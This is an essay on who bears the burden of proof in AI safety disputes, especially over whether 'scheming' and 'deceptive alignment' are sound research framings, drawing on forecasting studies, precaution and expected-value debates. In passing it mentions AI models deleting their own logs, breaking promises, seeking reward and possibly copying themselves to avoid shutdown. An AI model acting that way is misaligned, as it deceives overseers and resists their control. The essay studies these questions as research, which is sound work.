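Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that a demand for proof can stop people from collecting it. They quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible defect could help the other side in a lawsuit. If governments act only on evidence of harm, and companies can avoid regulation by not recording that evidence, governments will have little to act on.

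Casper and colleagues' solution is to distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that a lack of scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation. But they think it is a reason to introduce process regulation sooner, because such rules produce the missing information. They propose fifteen of these measures, including a register of advanced models, independent risk assessments, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers.

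Registering a model restricts a developer very little, which removes much of the conflict with Narayanan and Kapoor. The official who opposed a cap on training could still require developers to report incidents. Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the campaigns that tobacco and fossil fuel companies ran to delay regulation. The comparison shows that people can misuse demands for evidence, but a reader still has to judge each demand on its merits.

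Their measures don't depend on any one account of the danger, which is an advantage if some accounts are confused. A developer can report that a model deleted its own logs without deciding whether it was scheming. Independent risk assessments are harder to separate from the dispute, because an assessor has to decide what to look for.

Geoffrey Irving does not expect researchers to settle the most basic disagreements about AI safety before it is too late to change course. He was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, where Summerfield and colleagues wrote their warning about research on scheming, and is now chief scientist of Resolution, a non-profit that works on alignment. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that superhuman AI will kill everyone at about 50%. He wants to pause AI development now.

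Irving gave his reasons in an interview with Reed (2026) for the 80,000 Hours Podcast. All the evidence about alignment comes from models that are still below human level in important respects, and he expects their behaviour to change in some way when they become better than the people supervising them. He described a model at DeepMind that had learned not to make racist statements when it answered factual questions. After his team trained it to write poetry, it would write racist poems. Developers could correct that mistake, just as they can try again when a new model turns out to be weak, but a serious failure of alignment in a superhuman system might be irreversible.

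This is a strong argument against requiring proof of catastrophe before acting, but a weaker one for the figure of 50%. Irving says the figure is not precise and that he uses it to stress how much remains unresolved, but an unresolved question need not have even odds, as the survival stories showed. Whether a framing is confused still matters to Resolution's work, though Irving also warns against diverting urgent discussions into thorny disputes, which might seem to include this one. Resolution plans to use mathematical models to study problems that arise above human level, where experiments are not yet possible. This work needs clear concepts even more than experiments do, because no observed behaviour can correct a bad definition.

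### From a developer's duty to a critic's

Even if developers have a duty to show that their systems are safe, that does not oblige a critic who wants to retire "prevent deceptive alignment" to show that the framing is useless. Developers have their duty because they create the danger and hold the information about it, and a critic of the concept of scheming usually does neither. The two would also have to prove different things. A company that sells a sedative must show that the drug does not harm patients. A doctor who thinks that "nervous exhaustion" is not a real illness does not have to show that the sedative is safe, and the company must still run its safety trials even if the doctor is right.

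Regulators can also take precautions without asking researchers to believe anything new. To set a safe dose of a chemical for humans, toxicologists usually take a dose that was acceptable in animals and divide it by 100. The division is a margin of safety to use until better information is available, not a conclusion that people are 100 times as sensitive as animals. Similarly, a regulator could presume that a new model might deceive its testers while researchers continued to argue about scheming. But toxicologists can apply their rule because everyone knows what a dose is, whereas a regulator who wanted a margin of safety against scheming would have to say what developers should measure.

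A defender of this view needs an extra premise to get from the developer's duty to prove safety to a duty for the critic. The premise is that nobody can show an AI system to be safe without research under this particular framing. If that is true, developers could not prove safety once the framing was retired, so anyone who proposed retiring it would have to explain how they could manage without it. The premise has some appeal for deceptive alignment, because a model that behaved well only during tests would pass every ordinary test, and a developer has to rule out that possibility somehow.

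But the critic denies this premise. If no result would count as preventing deceptive alignment, no result under that framing can help show that a model is safe. The defender must show that the framing can produce usable results, as Højmark and colleagues did for reward-seeking. So the framing's defender bears the burden of proof, even if developers must still prove that their systems are safe.

A defender might try to avoid this by applying precaution to the decision to drop a line of safety research. The defender would argue that dropping the research is dangerous, so the critic who proposes dropping it must prove that doing so will cause no harm.

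The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that strong precaution is paralysing, because it forbids every action that might cause serious harm, and almost any action might, including doing nothing. Applied to AI, it would forbid both pausing development, which could delay cures for diseases, and continuing it, which could end in catastrophe. Defenders of precaution reply that most versions apply only to severe threats, and that the dangers of regulating and not regulating are seldom equal, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Sachs adds that a government can take account of dangers on both sides by requiring a firm to prove that the benefits of its product outweigh the harms.

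These replies are fairly convincing about AI development, because humanity could recover from a delay but not from extinction. They are much less convincing about retiring a framing. Researchers may fail to prevent the same catastrophe either by dropping a sound framing or by keeping a confused one and spending years on a question that has no answer. The worst outcome is equally bad either way, so precaution alone does not favour keeping or dropping the framing. To decide, researchers need evidence about which mistake is more likely for that particular framing.

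## The view that neither side starts with the burden

Dare and Kingsbury think that unequal burdens of proof make sense in only a few activities, and that people have wrongly generalised from these to reasoning as a whole. Many textbooks on critical thinking teach that one side has the burden in almost any argument, and philosophers have long relied on this idea while disagreeing about which side it is. Dare and Kingsbury cite a dialogue by George Berkeley in which they think both speakers are mistaken. Hylas, who believes in matter, can give no good reason for his belief but means to keep it until someone refutes it, and his opponent replies that whoever affirms something must prove it.

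### Courts, debates and ladders

Activities that suit unequal burdens of proof have an aim that matters more than truth. In a formal debate, an adjudicator who notices an error in one team's case may not penalise it unless the other team points it out. A debate tests the debaters' skill, and this rule would be absurd if the aim were to settle the question. Truth matters more in criminal courts, but protecting rights comes first. When New Zealand police found cannabis in the pocket of Chris Fowlie, a leading campaigner for marijuana law reform, the judge ruled that the search was unreasonable, excluded the evidence and dismissed the charge. The judge could do this without believing that Fowlie had no cannabis. A court that presumes innocence acts as if the accused were innocent, without taking a position on whether they are.

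Safety decisions work in a similar way. Tim hires a handyman to clear leaves from his upstairs gutters. The handyman's ladder is too short, so Tim offers his own and says it is safe. Most people would agree that Tim has to show that it is safe, and the usual explanation is that he made the assertion. Dare and Kingsbury think the real reason is that a fall is much worse than a blocked gutter. Their explanation seems better, because Tim would still have to show that the ladder was safe if he had said nothing and the handyman had hesitated when he saw it.

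Science and philosophy aim mainly at truth. Dare and Kingsbury argue that treating one view as the default in these fields makes mistakes more likely, because people hold the default to a lower standard of evidence than its rivals. In the early 1980s, for example, doctors believed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. Two Australian gastroenterologists, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, began reporting in 1983 that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, was involved. That year the Australian Gastroenterology Society rejected only eight of the 67 papers submitted to its annual meeting, including Marshall's. He later swallowed the bacteria to give himself gastritis. A 1988 trial clearly showed the bacterium's role, but the US National Institutes of Health did not accept antibiotics as the standard treatment until 1994.

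Many scientists would say that a new theory should have to prove itself. Dare and Kingsbury think both sides bear the same burden of proof, though they agree that the new theory's supporters usually have more work to do. Those supporters have to gather evidence, while supporters of the accepted theory can point to evidence that others have already gathered.

Dare and Kingsbury acknowledge a complication in the ulcer case. The existing drugs healed about 95% of ulcers within several weeks and were very safe, whereas the first widely used antibiotic for the bacterium had known side effects. So doctors may have been right to demand stronger evidence before changing their prescriptions. But this is a reason for caution about prescribing, and it does not excuse how the society handled Marshall's paper. A doctor in 1985 could have taken his evidence seriously while still prescribing the old drugs.

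The same separation is possible for AI. Whether "prevent deceptive alignment" is a confused framing is a question about truth. A critic who says the phrase refers to nothing definite must give reasons, and so must a defender who says it refers to something definite. If neither has good reasons, the question stays open. Whether to deploy a model is more like the question about Tim's ladder. The developer has to show that the model is safe, as stronger forms of the precautionary principle also require.

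Dare and Kingsbury allow exceptions where an unequal burden helps people find the truth. Someone selling a used car knows more about it than the buyer but has a motive to hide its faults, so the law leaves the buyer to look for them. In income tax, the burden is on the taxpayer, who has the records. Together, these rules suggest a way to divide the work when a framing is disputed. Researchers who use the word "scheming" should say what would count as evidence, since they know best what they mean by it, and critics should look for flaws because they have the stronger motive to find them.

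Neither side wins the whole dispute by default. Pigliucci and Boudry (2013), in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, distinguish a global burden, which stays with one party throughout a discussion, from local burdens, which apply to single steps and pass back and forth.

### Priors instead of burdens

Some people, including some in the debate over whether to pause AI development, would rather drop talk of burdens of proof and have each person state a prior and explain it. They complain that a claim about the burden often hides a choice of comparison. For example, someone who says that supporters of vaccination must prove their case, because it is unusual to put things in your body, has already decided to class vaccines with foreign substances. Similarly, a person who compares AI with earlier technologies will expect advocates of a pause to prove their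 case, while a person who compares it with an approaching asteroid will expect opponents of a pause to prove theirs. If both state their priors, they can at least argue about which comparison is better.

A weakness of this proposal is that either person can claim a different prior without defending it. Pigliucci and Boudry try to prevent this by basing priors on agreement among the relevant experts. A believer in alien visitors may think any unexplained sighting is probably a spaceship, but most astronomers consider such visits extremely improbable, so the believer needs strong evidence. Pigliucci and Boudry also reject the rule that the burden falls on whoever makes the positive claim, because rewording can turn a positive claim into a negative one. For example, "AI will be safe" and "AI will not cause a catastrophe" can express the same prediction.

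This view conflicts with Dare and Kingsbury's, since it gives the believer in aliens a heavier burden even when only truth is at stake. In practice the two views may differ little, because the astronomers' low prior summarises evidence about physics and engineering that Dare and Kingsbury would also let them cite. For AI, however, there is no consensus to cite, as the spread of experts' estimates in the 2022 forecasting tournament showed. It is also unclear who the relevant experts are. Pigliucci and Boudry do not count the consensus among believers in UFOs, because those believers have not convinced other scientists. A critic of research on scheming might discount agreement among its small group of authors for the same reason.

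Giving a single number can also make people seem to know more than they do. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die in *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*. Suppose you know that one side has a star and two do not, but you know nothing about the other three. If someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, 1/6 is a reasonable answer, since only one side certainly has one. If they ask whether a star could come up, you might say 4/6. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from this kind of ignorance, so two figures may describe it better than one.

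Priors are even harder to use when a problem is called confused, because a confused claim has no prior probability. But people can still estimate the probability that the problem is confused, and argue about that estimate.

### Risks that resist analysis

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, noticed that people who study existential risks tend to worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. He explained why in a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum. When someone first hears of a possible threat to human survival, it may be reasonable to give it a probability of about 10%. If researchers could then understand the threat much better, there would be about a 90% chance that they would become less worried. But they can gain that understanding of only some risks, so they stay worried about the others.

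If there are ten such risks, each with a probability of 10%, and researchers can resolve five of them, they will probably dismiss four or five of those. The other five stay at 10%, so an outsider will see people worrying about the risks they understand least. Garfinkel thinks concern about misaligned AI might mostly reflect this effect. Climate scientists have tested models and records of past temperature changes, while people who study misaligned AI have had to rely on loose analogies, ambiguous concepts and the behaviour of systems that may be very unlike future ones.

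He thinks a person can still reasonably concentrate on AI now, even though their efforts will probably look a bit misguided afterwards. They may expect that clearer thinking would probably show the risk from AI to be small, but they cannot rule out that it would show the risk to be much larger. In the example, each of the five remaining risks still has a 10% chance of being real, and expecting to stop worrying about a risk one day does not make it less likely.

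Garfinkel's argument is a good defence of worrying about a danger, but it also shows how confused framings can survive. Research removes a false alarm by producing a result that counts against it. If a framing is so confused that no result would count against it, research cannot remove it this way, and it may outlast better framings that someone refuted. The argument justifies attention to AI while the matter is unclear, but it does not show that any particular way of describing the danger will make the matter clearer.

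Garfinkel also noticed that people start from very different priors. Some ask how the world would look different if AI were not going to kill everyone, as if they started with a high probability and needed evidence to lower it. Others, including Garfinkel, start with a low probability and expect someone to give them reasons to raise it. When evidence is scarce, much of that difference remains.

### Undoing an update

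A person who accepts that an argument was confused still has to work out what to believe without it. Imagine a journalist who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. One argument, the counting argument for scheming, had multiplied her odds by five. She now thinks that it depends on a confused idea of what a goal is, so she takes it out:

odds of 1 to 4, divided by 5 = odds of 1 to 20, or about 5%

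She should not drop to zero, because the remaining 5% came from other considerations the critic has not addressed. If she is only half convinced that the argument is confused, she might average 20% and 5%, which gives about 12%.

The result changes if her other arguments used the same concept. Suppose an argument from instrumental convergence had doubled her odds, and it also fails if "goal" is confused. Without it, her odds are 1 to 40, or about 2.4%. But she may also have halved her odds because language models seem to learn human goals from human writing. If she removes that argument too, she is back at 1 to 20. A critic who attacks a concept as basic as "goal" therefore can't assume that the odds will go down. Evidence that doesn't rely on the concept, such as the promises that the o3 snapshots broke, keeps whatever weight it had.

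The hard part is knowing how far each argument originally moved her. She probably never wrote it down, and she may have counted two versions of one argument as separate reasons.

### Two months of argument

In April and May 2023, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute tested what happens when eleven people concerned about AI risk and eleven sceptics give each other reasons at length. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), describe the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that paid for the project, recommended most of the concerned group.

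The participants read background material, debated online and had regular video calls with someone from the other group, in which each had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They forecast the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
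|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

At the start, a typical sceptic would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 333 to reach the concerned group's estimate, and by the end still needed about 208. The debate caused little of even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to respond to AI. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, because the two groups could summarise each other's arguments well.

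They also looked for questions that would mostly be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. Of about 250 ideas, the one expected to bring them closest together was whether METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a model that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%. This is an average over both possible answers, so a positive finding could still change a sceptic's estimate a lot.

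Much of the disagreement was about starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others. The groups were much closer on a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including very low human well-being. The median sceptic gave this wider set a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 40%.

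One reader commented below *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project, that the burden of proof was on the concerned group because it predicted a break with history. Another replied that this was not a sporting contest, where people get credit for a good attempt at defending a difficult position. Dare and Kingsbury would probably say that the first reader had found a difference in how much work each side has to do. The sceptics can cite an existing historical record, but they still have to show that it is a good guide to AI.

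The project had 22 participants, whom the organisers chose because they disagreed, so it cannot show that argument about AI is useless. Other adversarial collaborations have also had mixed results. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

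Forecasting records have not settled the matter either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports on the first 38 questions with known answers from the 2022 tournament, in which the sceptics had also taken part. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that AI made on four benchmarks, and experts had given it 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely. Participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on existential risk, so neither camp can use its record to shift the burden to the other, even though these results might seem to favour people who worry about AI.

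A larger study, *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first posted in December 2025), examined disagreements between commentators who were not debating each other directly. It used language models to break down the arguments that guests made about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, then compared more than 9,000 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk to find the root of each disagreement. About 40% of the roots were claims about causes, 26% were forecasts, 19% were current facts, 11% were values, and only about 4% were definitions.

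For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from AI's failures. Research could help answer both questions.

However, the 4% is a poor measure of confusion. The method finds places where two speakers make incompatible claims, so it misses cases where both use "goal" in the same muddled way. The models also had to infer about 40% of the speakers' definitions because the speakers didn't state them.

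### When someone has to decide

An obvious objection to equal burdens is that the evidence may not settle a question that somebody still has to decide. Solum, in *You Prove It! Why Should I?* (1994), distinguishes two cases where courts face this problem. In one, Tom burns his mother's will after reading it. Nobody can recover the text, but it probably favoured his brother, so a court can place the burden on Tom and expect to be right more often than not. In the other, a company shreds its files under a routine policy a few days before a rival sues it. Nobody knows what the files would have shown, but the court must still rule for one side.

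In the second case, Solum argues, the court can't choose the burden that makes a correct ruling more likely, so it has to choose on other grounds, such as fairness or discouraging companies from destroying evidence. Dare and Kingsbury can accept this, because they object to treating a default as a finding, not to using defaults in decisions. A committee with money for one project must choose between a study of scheming and something else, even if its members can't tell whether "scheming" is confused. If it rejects the study, that decides how the money is spent but doesn't show whether the concept is confused.

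Solum's point about incentives also suggests how a committee could use its default. It could agree to renew a grant only if the researchers had said beforehand which results would count against them. The next committee would then be better informed, even if the first had to decide in ignorance.

The objection still has some force, because funding decisions affect what people can find out. After funders withdrew from research on ape language, fewer people were left to produce evidence for either side. A loss of funding can therefore lead people to treat a question as settled when nobody has answered it.

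### What each side would owe

Equal duties need to be specific enough for people to notice when someone neglects them. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes eight principles that require more of researchers as the stakes rise. Under these principles, people doing early conceptual work should label conjectures as conjectures, keep a register of their uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. If they want their experiments to steer research agendas, they should also report failures and give others what they need to repeat the work. A claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk needs an independent team to try to break it.

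Navaie does not think that all burdens are equal. He calls the burden in alignment "sharply asymmetric and precautionary", because some failures would be irreversible. That fits a claim that a system is safe, where Tim's ladder is the right comparison. But much of the code applies to anyone who makes a claim, and it can be adapted to a dispute over a confused framing. Together with Dare and Kingsbury's requirement that everyone give reasons, it would produce duties roughly like these:

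- Both sides say what they mean. The defender says what "scheming" refers to in a real system and what would count as preventing it. The critic says which concept fails, and whether it refers to nothing or runs two things together.
- Both answer the best version of the opposing case. A critic of reward-seeking has to deal with the test that Højmark and colleagues built, as well as with older and looser writing. A defender can't answer Belrose and Pope by promising a better argument later.
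- Both say in advance what would change their minds, and report it if it happens.
- The critic says which other arguments fall with the disputed concept, and the defender says which survive.
- Both disclose their interests. A defender's salary may depend on the framing, and a critic may work for a developer that would prefer fewer safety rules.

Alignment researchers meet some of these duties better than others. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations substantively, but none cited an independent check of its central claim. The figures are preliminary because he coded the papers alone and is still working on a larger sample.

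Navaie's sliding scale also applies to critics. Someone who writes an essay doubting that AI systems have goals is doing exploratory work, and can fairly offer a conjecture. If the same person asks funders to retire the problem "prevent deceptive alignment", they are trying to steer a research agenda and should have to offer stronger support for their view. The same goes for a defender who moves from suggesting that models might scheme to asking for a research programme on scheming.

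## Whether catastrophic stakes justify work on a doubtful problem

A defender who cannot strongly support a framing may appeal to the stakes. They may argue that if AI could kill everyone, work with even a small chance of preventing that is worth doing, and nobody has to show that the framing is probably sound.

### Eight million lives

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) argues that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, that would surely be worth doing, because it would save over eight million lives in expectation. An expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, so the figure here is 0.1% of about 8.2 billion people. The work would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving everyone and would otherwise make no difference to whether humanity survives.

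Gowers wrote this in October, after joining the advisory panel of a new institute where mathematicians will study AI safety. Until recently he worried more about climate change, and he says he doesn't know how worried about AI he ought to be. Someone that unsure can still make the argument, because it seems to require only some chance that the danger is real and some chance that the remedy would work.

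A cut of 0.1% can be absolute or relative, an ambiguity that Thorstad (2023) points out in similar claims in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. If the risk is 10%, an absolute cut of 0.1 percentage points lowers it to 9.9% and saves 8.2 million lives in expectation, while a relative cut of 0.1% lowers it only to 9.99% and saves 820,000. Gowers's figure requires the absolute cut, which is much harder to achieve.

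Gowers counts only people alive now. Other writers include the enormous number of people who might live later. Thorstad discusses a calculation by Nick Bostrom, who imagined a billion people living on Earth for another billion years and concluded that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. Thorstad replies that this cut is far larger than it sounds, because humanity would also have to survive every later danger. Even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long requires a risk of extinction below about two in a million per century. If the risk stayed at 20% per century, humanity could expect only about four more centuries. The argument from stakes is therefore stronger when it counts only people alive now.

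The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, turns the argument into a rule about the burden of proof. The worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before anyone may safely ignore it, so those who dismiss a catastrophic risk have much more to prove than those who take it seriously. Emergency rooms already follow this rule when they treat many patients as possible heart attack victims who turn out to be fine, because missing a real heart attack is so much worse. Price was criticising a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He argued that the editors could not have had the expertise to be as certain as a dismissal required, though he did not claim they were wrong about AI.

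His rule is sensible, but it applies to dismissing a danger, and a critic can retire a framing without doing that.

### When a low estimate may be wrong

To ignore a danger this large, a person needs to be very confident that its probability is tiny, and such confidence is hard to justify. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is really the chance of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument, the full probability is:

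P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument contains a serious flaw and, if it does, a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe. The total chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The chance of a flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones.

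The loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 suggests that an official risk figure can be far wrong. Price reports that NASA's managers aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman asked put the risk at about one in 100.

This reasoning is less of a problem for AI sceptics than one might expect, because few of them rely on probabilities as low as one in a billion. The correction barely changes moderate probabilities and lowers very high ones, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a forecaster has an argument that makes catastrophe 99% likely, gives it an 80% chance of being sound, and would otherwise put the risk at 10%. Her estimate should be about 81%.

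The formula also applies to framings. Suppose a reader finds a critic's case against "scheming" convincing but allows a 20% chance that it contains a mistake. Even if the case is mistaken, the framing may be confused for another reason. If the framing has a 25% chance of being sound when the case is mistaken, and no chance when the case is correct, the reader should give it a 5% chance of being sound rather than 20%.

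### How much a one per cent chance can support

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell builds on the work of Ord and colleagues in *Rule high stakes in, not out* (2025), partly in response to Thorstad's criticism of longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a priority. Thorstad had argued that saving humanity from one danger has astronomical value only if the later dangers are small. This requires the "time of perils" hypothesis, that existential risk is high now but will soon become very low and stay low. Thorstad thought the hypothesis was probably false and the arguments for it inconclusive.

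Chappell replies that a probably false hypothesis can still determine what we should do. Suppose you are 99% confident in a model on which a project saves ten lives, and 1% confident in a model on which it saves a million. The expected number of lives saved is about 10,010, and nearly all of them come from the model you think is wrong. To show that the stakes are low, a critic has to show that every credible model with high stakes is extremely improbable. Chappell allows one exception, for cases where an equally large possible harm cancels the possible benefit.

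Thorstad answered in December 2025 with *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. He complains that longtermists respond to criticism of an implausible claim by giving the claim a modest probability and pointing to the stakes, without offering much new evidence. Anyone can do this for any claim. He invents a "time of carols" hypothesis, on which people in the future will be tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols forever. This would be terrible, but no one should change their plans because of it, and Thorstad would give it a probability below 10^-100. People have to argue about which scenarios are plausible instead of replying with a rival one in which the singers are benevolent.

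He adds that tiny probabilities are normal for detailed claims about the future. Most such claims exclude one another, so they can't all have a 1% chance. The time of perils hypothesis, in the form that supports the largest estimates, combines four claims: that existential risk is now perhaps 10–20% per century, that it will fall within a few centuries, that it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more, and that it will then stay low for a million years or longer. If each claim had a 10% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be one in 10,000. Anyone who also relies on a doubtful decision theory or a disputed moral principle has to discount the stakes again for each, and multiplying the stakes by 1% three times leaves a millionth of them.

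Chappell replied in the comments that his exception already covered rival scenarios that cancel each other, and that the time of carols is not remotely as credible as the time of perils. He had offered the 1% as an illustration for readers who start from roughly his priors and had not tried to prove it. He objected that Thorstad, in his earlier paper, had treated "inconclusive" as enough to rule the hypothesis out.

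A reader of Chappell's post gave an example of the kind of argument Thorstad wants. The reader first objected that anyone who gives the time of perils a 10% chance must also believe that extinction in some distant century is absurdly improbable, but withdrew the objection after working through the mathematics. The expected length of humanity's future is unlimited even if the risk in each century falls only in inverse proportion to the number of centuries survived, to 1% in the hundredth century and 0.01% in the ten-thousandth. Someone who gives the time of perils a 10% chance therefore need not be wildly overconfident, though the calculation does not show that the risk will fall.

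Chappell is right that a small probability can matter, and Thorstad is right that someone has to justify it. A probability is easier to justify for the danger from AI than for the time of carols. Many specialists have examined the danger, and the median expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 3% chance. Probabilities for particular framings are harder to justify, because people can describe any number of ways AI might cause a catastrophe, and most of the descriptions will turn out to be wrong or useless. A defender who says that "deceptive alignment" surely has a 5% chance of being the right description still has to argue for that number.

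One way to justify the probability assigned to a catastrophe is to predict something short of it. In the comments on *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself*, a post on the forum LessWrong, 1a3orn says that someone who predicts doom by asteroid should be able to say where to look in the sky before the rest of us move underground. Another participant replied that people who expect AI to go well often make the same short-term predictions as people who expect doom, so the lack of distinctive predictions counts against both. That reply is fair in a dispute about the danger, but it doesn't help defend a framing of the problem, which should give researchers something to look for even if nobody has proposed a rival framing. The definition of reward-seeking, for example, led researchers to compare two copies of o3.

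### Pascal's mugging

Critics sometimes say that arguments from stakes are a form of Pascal's mugging. Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the name, which alludes to Blaise Pascal's argument that the chance of an eternal reward makes it worth believing in God. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) presents the mugging as a dialogue.

A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet anyway and promises to return ten times its contents the next day. Pascal refuses. He puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at one in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal replies that the more the mugger promises, the less likely he is to deliver. The mugger then says that he has magic powers and can give Pascal any number of happy days. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has such powers and will use them to keep any promise, however large. The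 wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal would give up one day for an expected 100, so he hands over the wallet.

Pascal goes wrong when he fixes the probability before he hears the offer, because the mugger can then choose a number large enough to outweigh it. His earlier answer, that larger promises are less credible, would have protected him. The same trick works with human extinction. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger describes a secret organisation preparing a deadly plague and reminds Pascal that ten quadrillion future people could depend on his decision.

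Defenders of AI safety usually reply that their probabilities are far larger than this. Price makes this reply, as does *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, which puts the chance of extinction in the next ten years at perhaps 1% and notes, for comparison, that about 1% of Americans are in prison or jail at any time. Even much smaller chances can be worth acting on. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* notes that people routinely protect themselves against one-in-a-million risks. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whom Thorstad quotes, give the example of wearing a seat belt on a 500-mile drive.

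However, the reply about extinction uses the wrong probability. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, imagines that God will toss a coin to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell. A stranger offers to make the coin land on heaven in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but you should still keep your wallet, because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin. The relevant probability is the chance that your action makes a difference. Thornley thinks this chance is high enough in AI safety, partly because most readers are only a few acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company.

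According to a comment on *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, the chance that humanity has a vast future to lose is also small. A high risk of extinction makes such a future less likely, so a defender who relies on septillions of descendants can't avoid the comparison to Pascal's wager by saying that extinction is probable.

If the defender counts only living people, the comparison with the mugger mostly fails, but the case for the work is also weaker. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of well-targeted spending has at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. At that lower bound, the spending would save an expected 82,000 people now alive, at about $12,000 each. Thorstad cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. The true chance of averting a catastrophe may be much higher,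 but at the lower bound, and without counting future generations, the stakes do not make AI safety the obvious choice.

### The value of work on a framing

All these arguments concern work on a danger. To apply them to a framing, we need to add the chance that the framing captures the danger, meaning that its concepts pick out what would cause the catastrophe well enough for its solutions to help. The expected number of lives that added work saves is then:

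chance the danger is real × chance the framing captures it × chance the added work averts it × lives at stake

Suppose the danger has a 10% chance of being real and, if it is real, a doubtful framing has a 5% chance of capturing it. If the framing does capture it, a new research project has a one in 10,000 chance of averting a catastrophe that would kill 8.2 billion people. Overall, the project saves about 4,100 lives in expectation. Now suppose that, if the danger is real, a better-posed framing has a 50% chance of capturing it.

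| Illustrative figures | Doubtful framing | Better-posed framing |
|---|---|---|
| Danger is real | 10% | 10% |
| Framing captures it | 5% | 50% |
| Added work averts it | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Lives at stake | 8.2 billion | 8.2 billion |
| Expected lives saved | 4,100 | 41,000 |

The probabilities are invented, but most of them do not affect the comparison. The better framing is worth ten times as much because 50% is ten times 5%. The same lives are at stake under both framings, so they cancel. If a defender counts a million future people for everyone alive today, the totals rise to 4.1 billion and 41 billion, but the ratio stays the same.

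The stakes do matter when a funder compares the doubtful framing with something outside AI. At $5,000 a life, saving 4,100 people with bed nets would cost $20.5 million, so a funder who accepts these figures should prefer the doubtful project if it costs less. But the same funder should prefer the better framing to the doubtful one whenever they cost the same. The defender's appeal to the stakes may therefore justify funding the doubtful project over bed nets, but not over the better framing.

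A critic who proposes moving money from one framing of a danger to another has to show that the second framing is more likely to lead to a solution. The critic does not have to meet the very high bar that Price sets for dismissing a danger, because the money would still go toward addressing it.

The chance of averting the catastrophe may differ between framings, since an established framing may have working methods and trained researchers that a new one lacks. In the example, the doubtful framing would need to make added work ten times as effective, with a one in 1,000 chance of success, to make up for its disadvantage. The formula also leaves out by-products. A test designed to catch scheming might expose a different fault, which would give the project some value even if the concept of "scheming" turned out to be confused.

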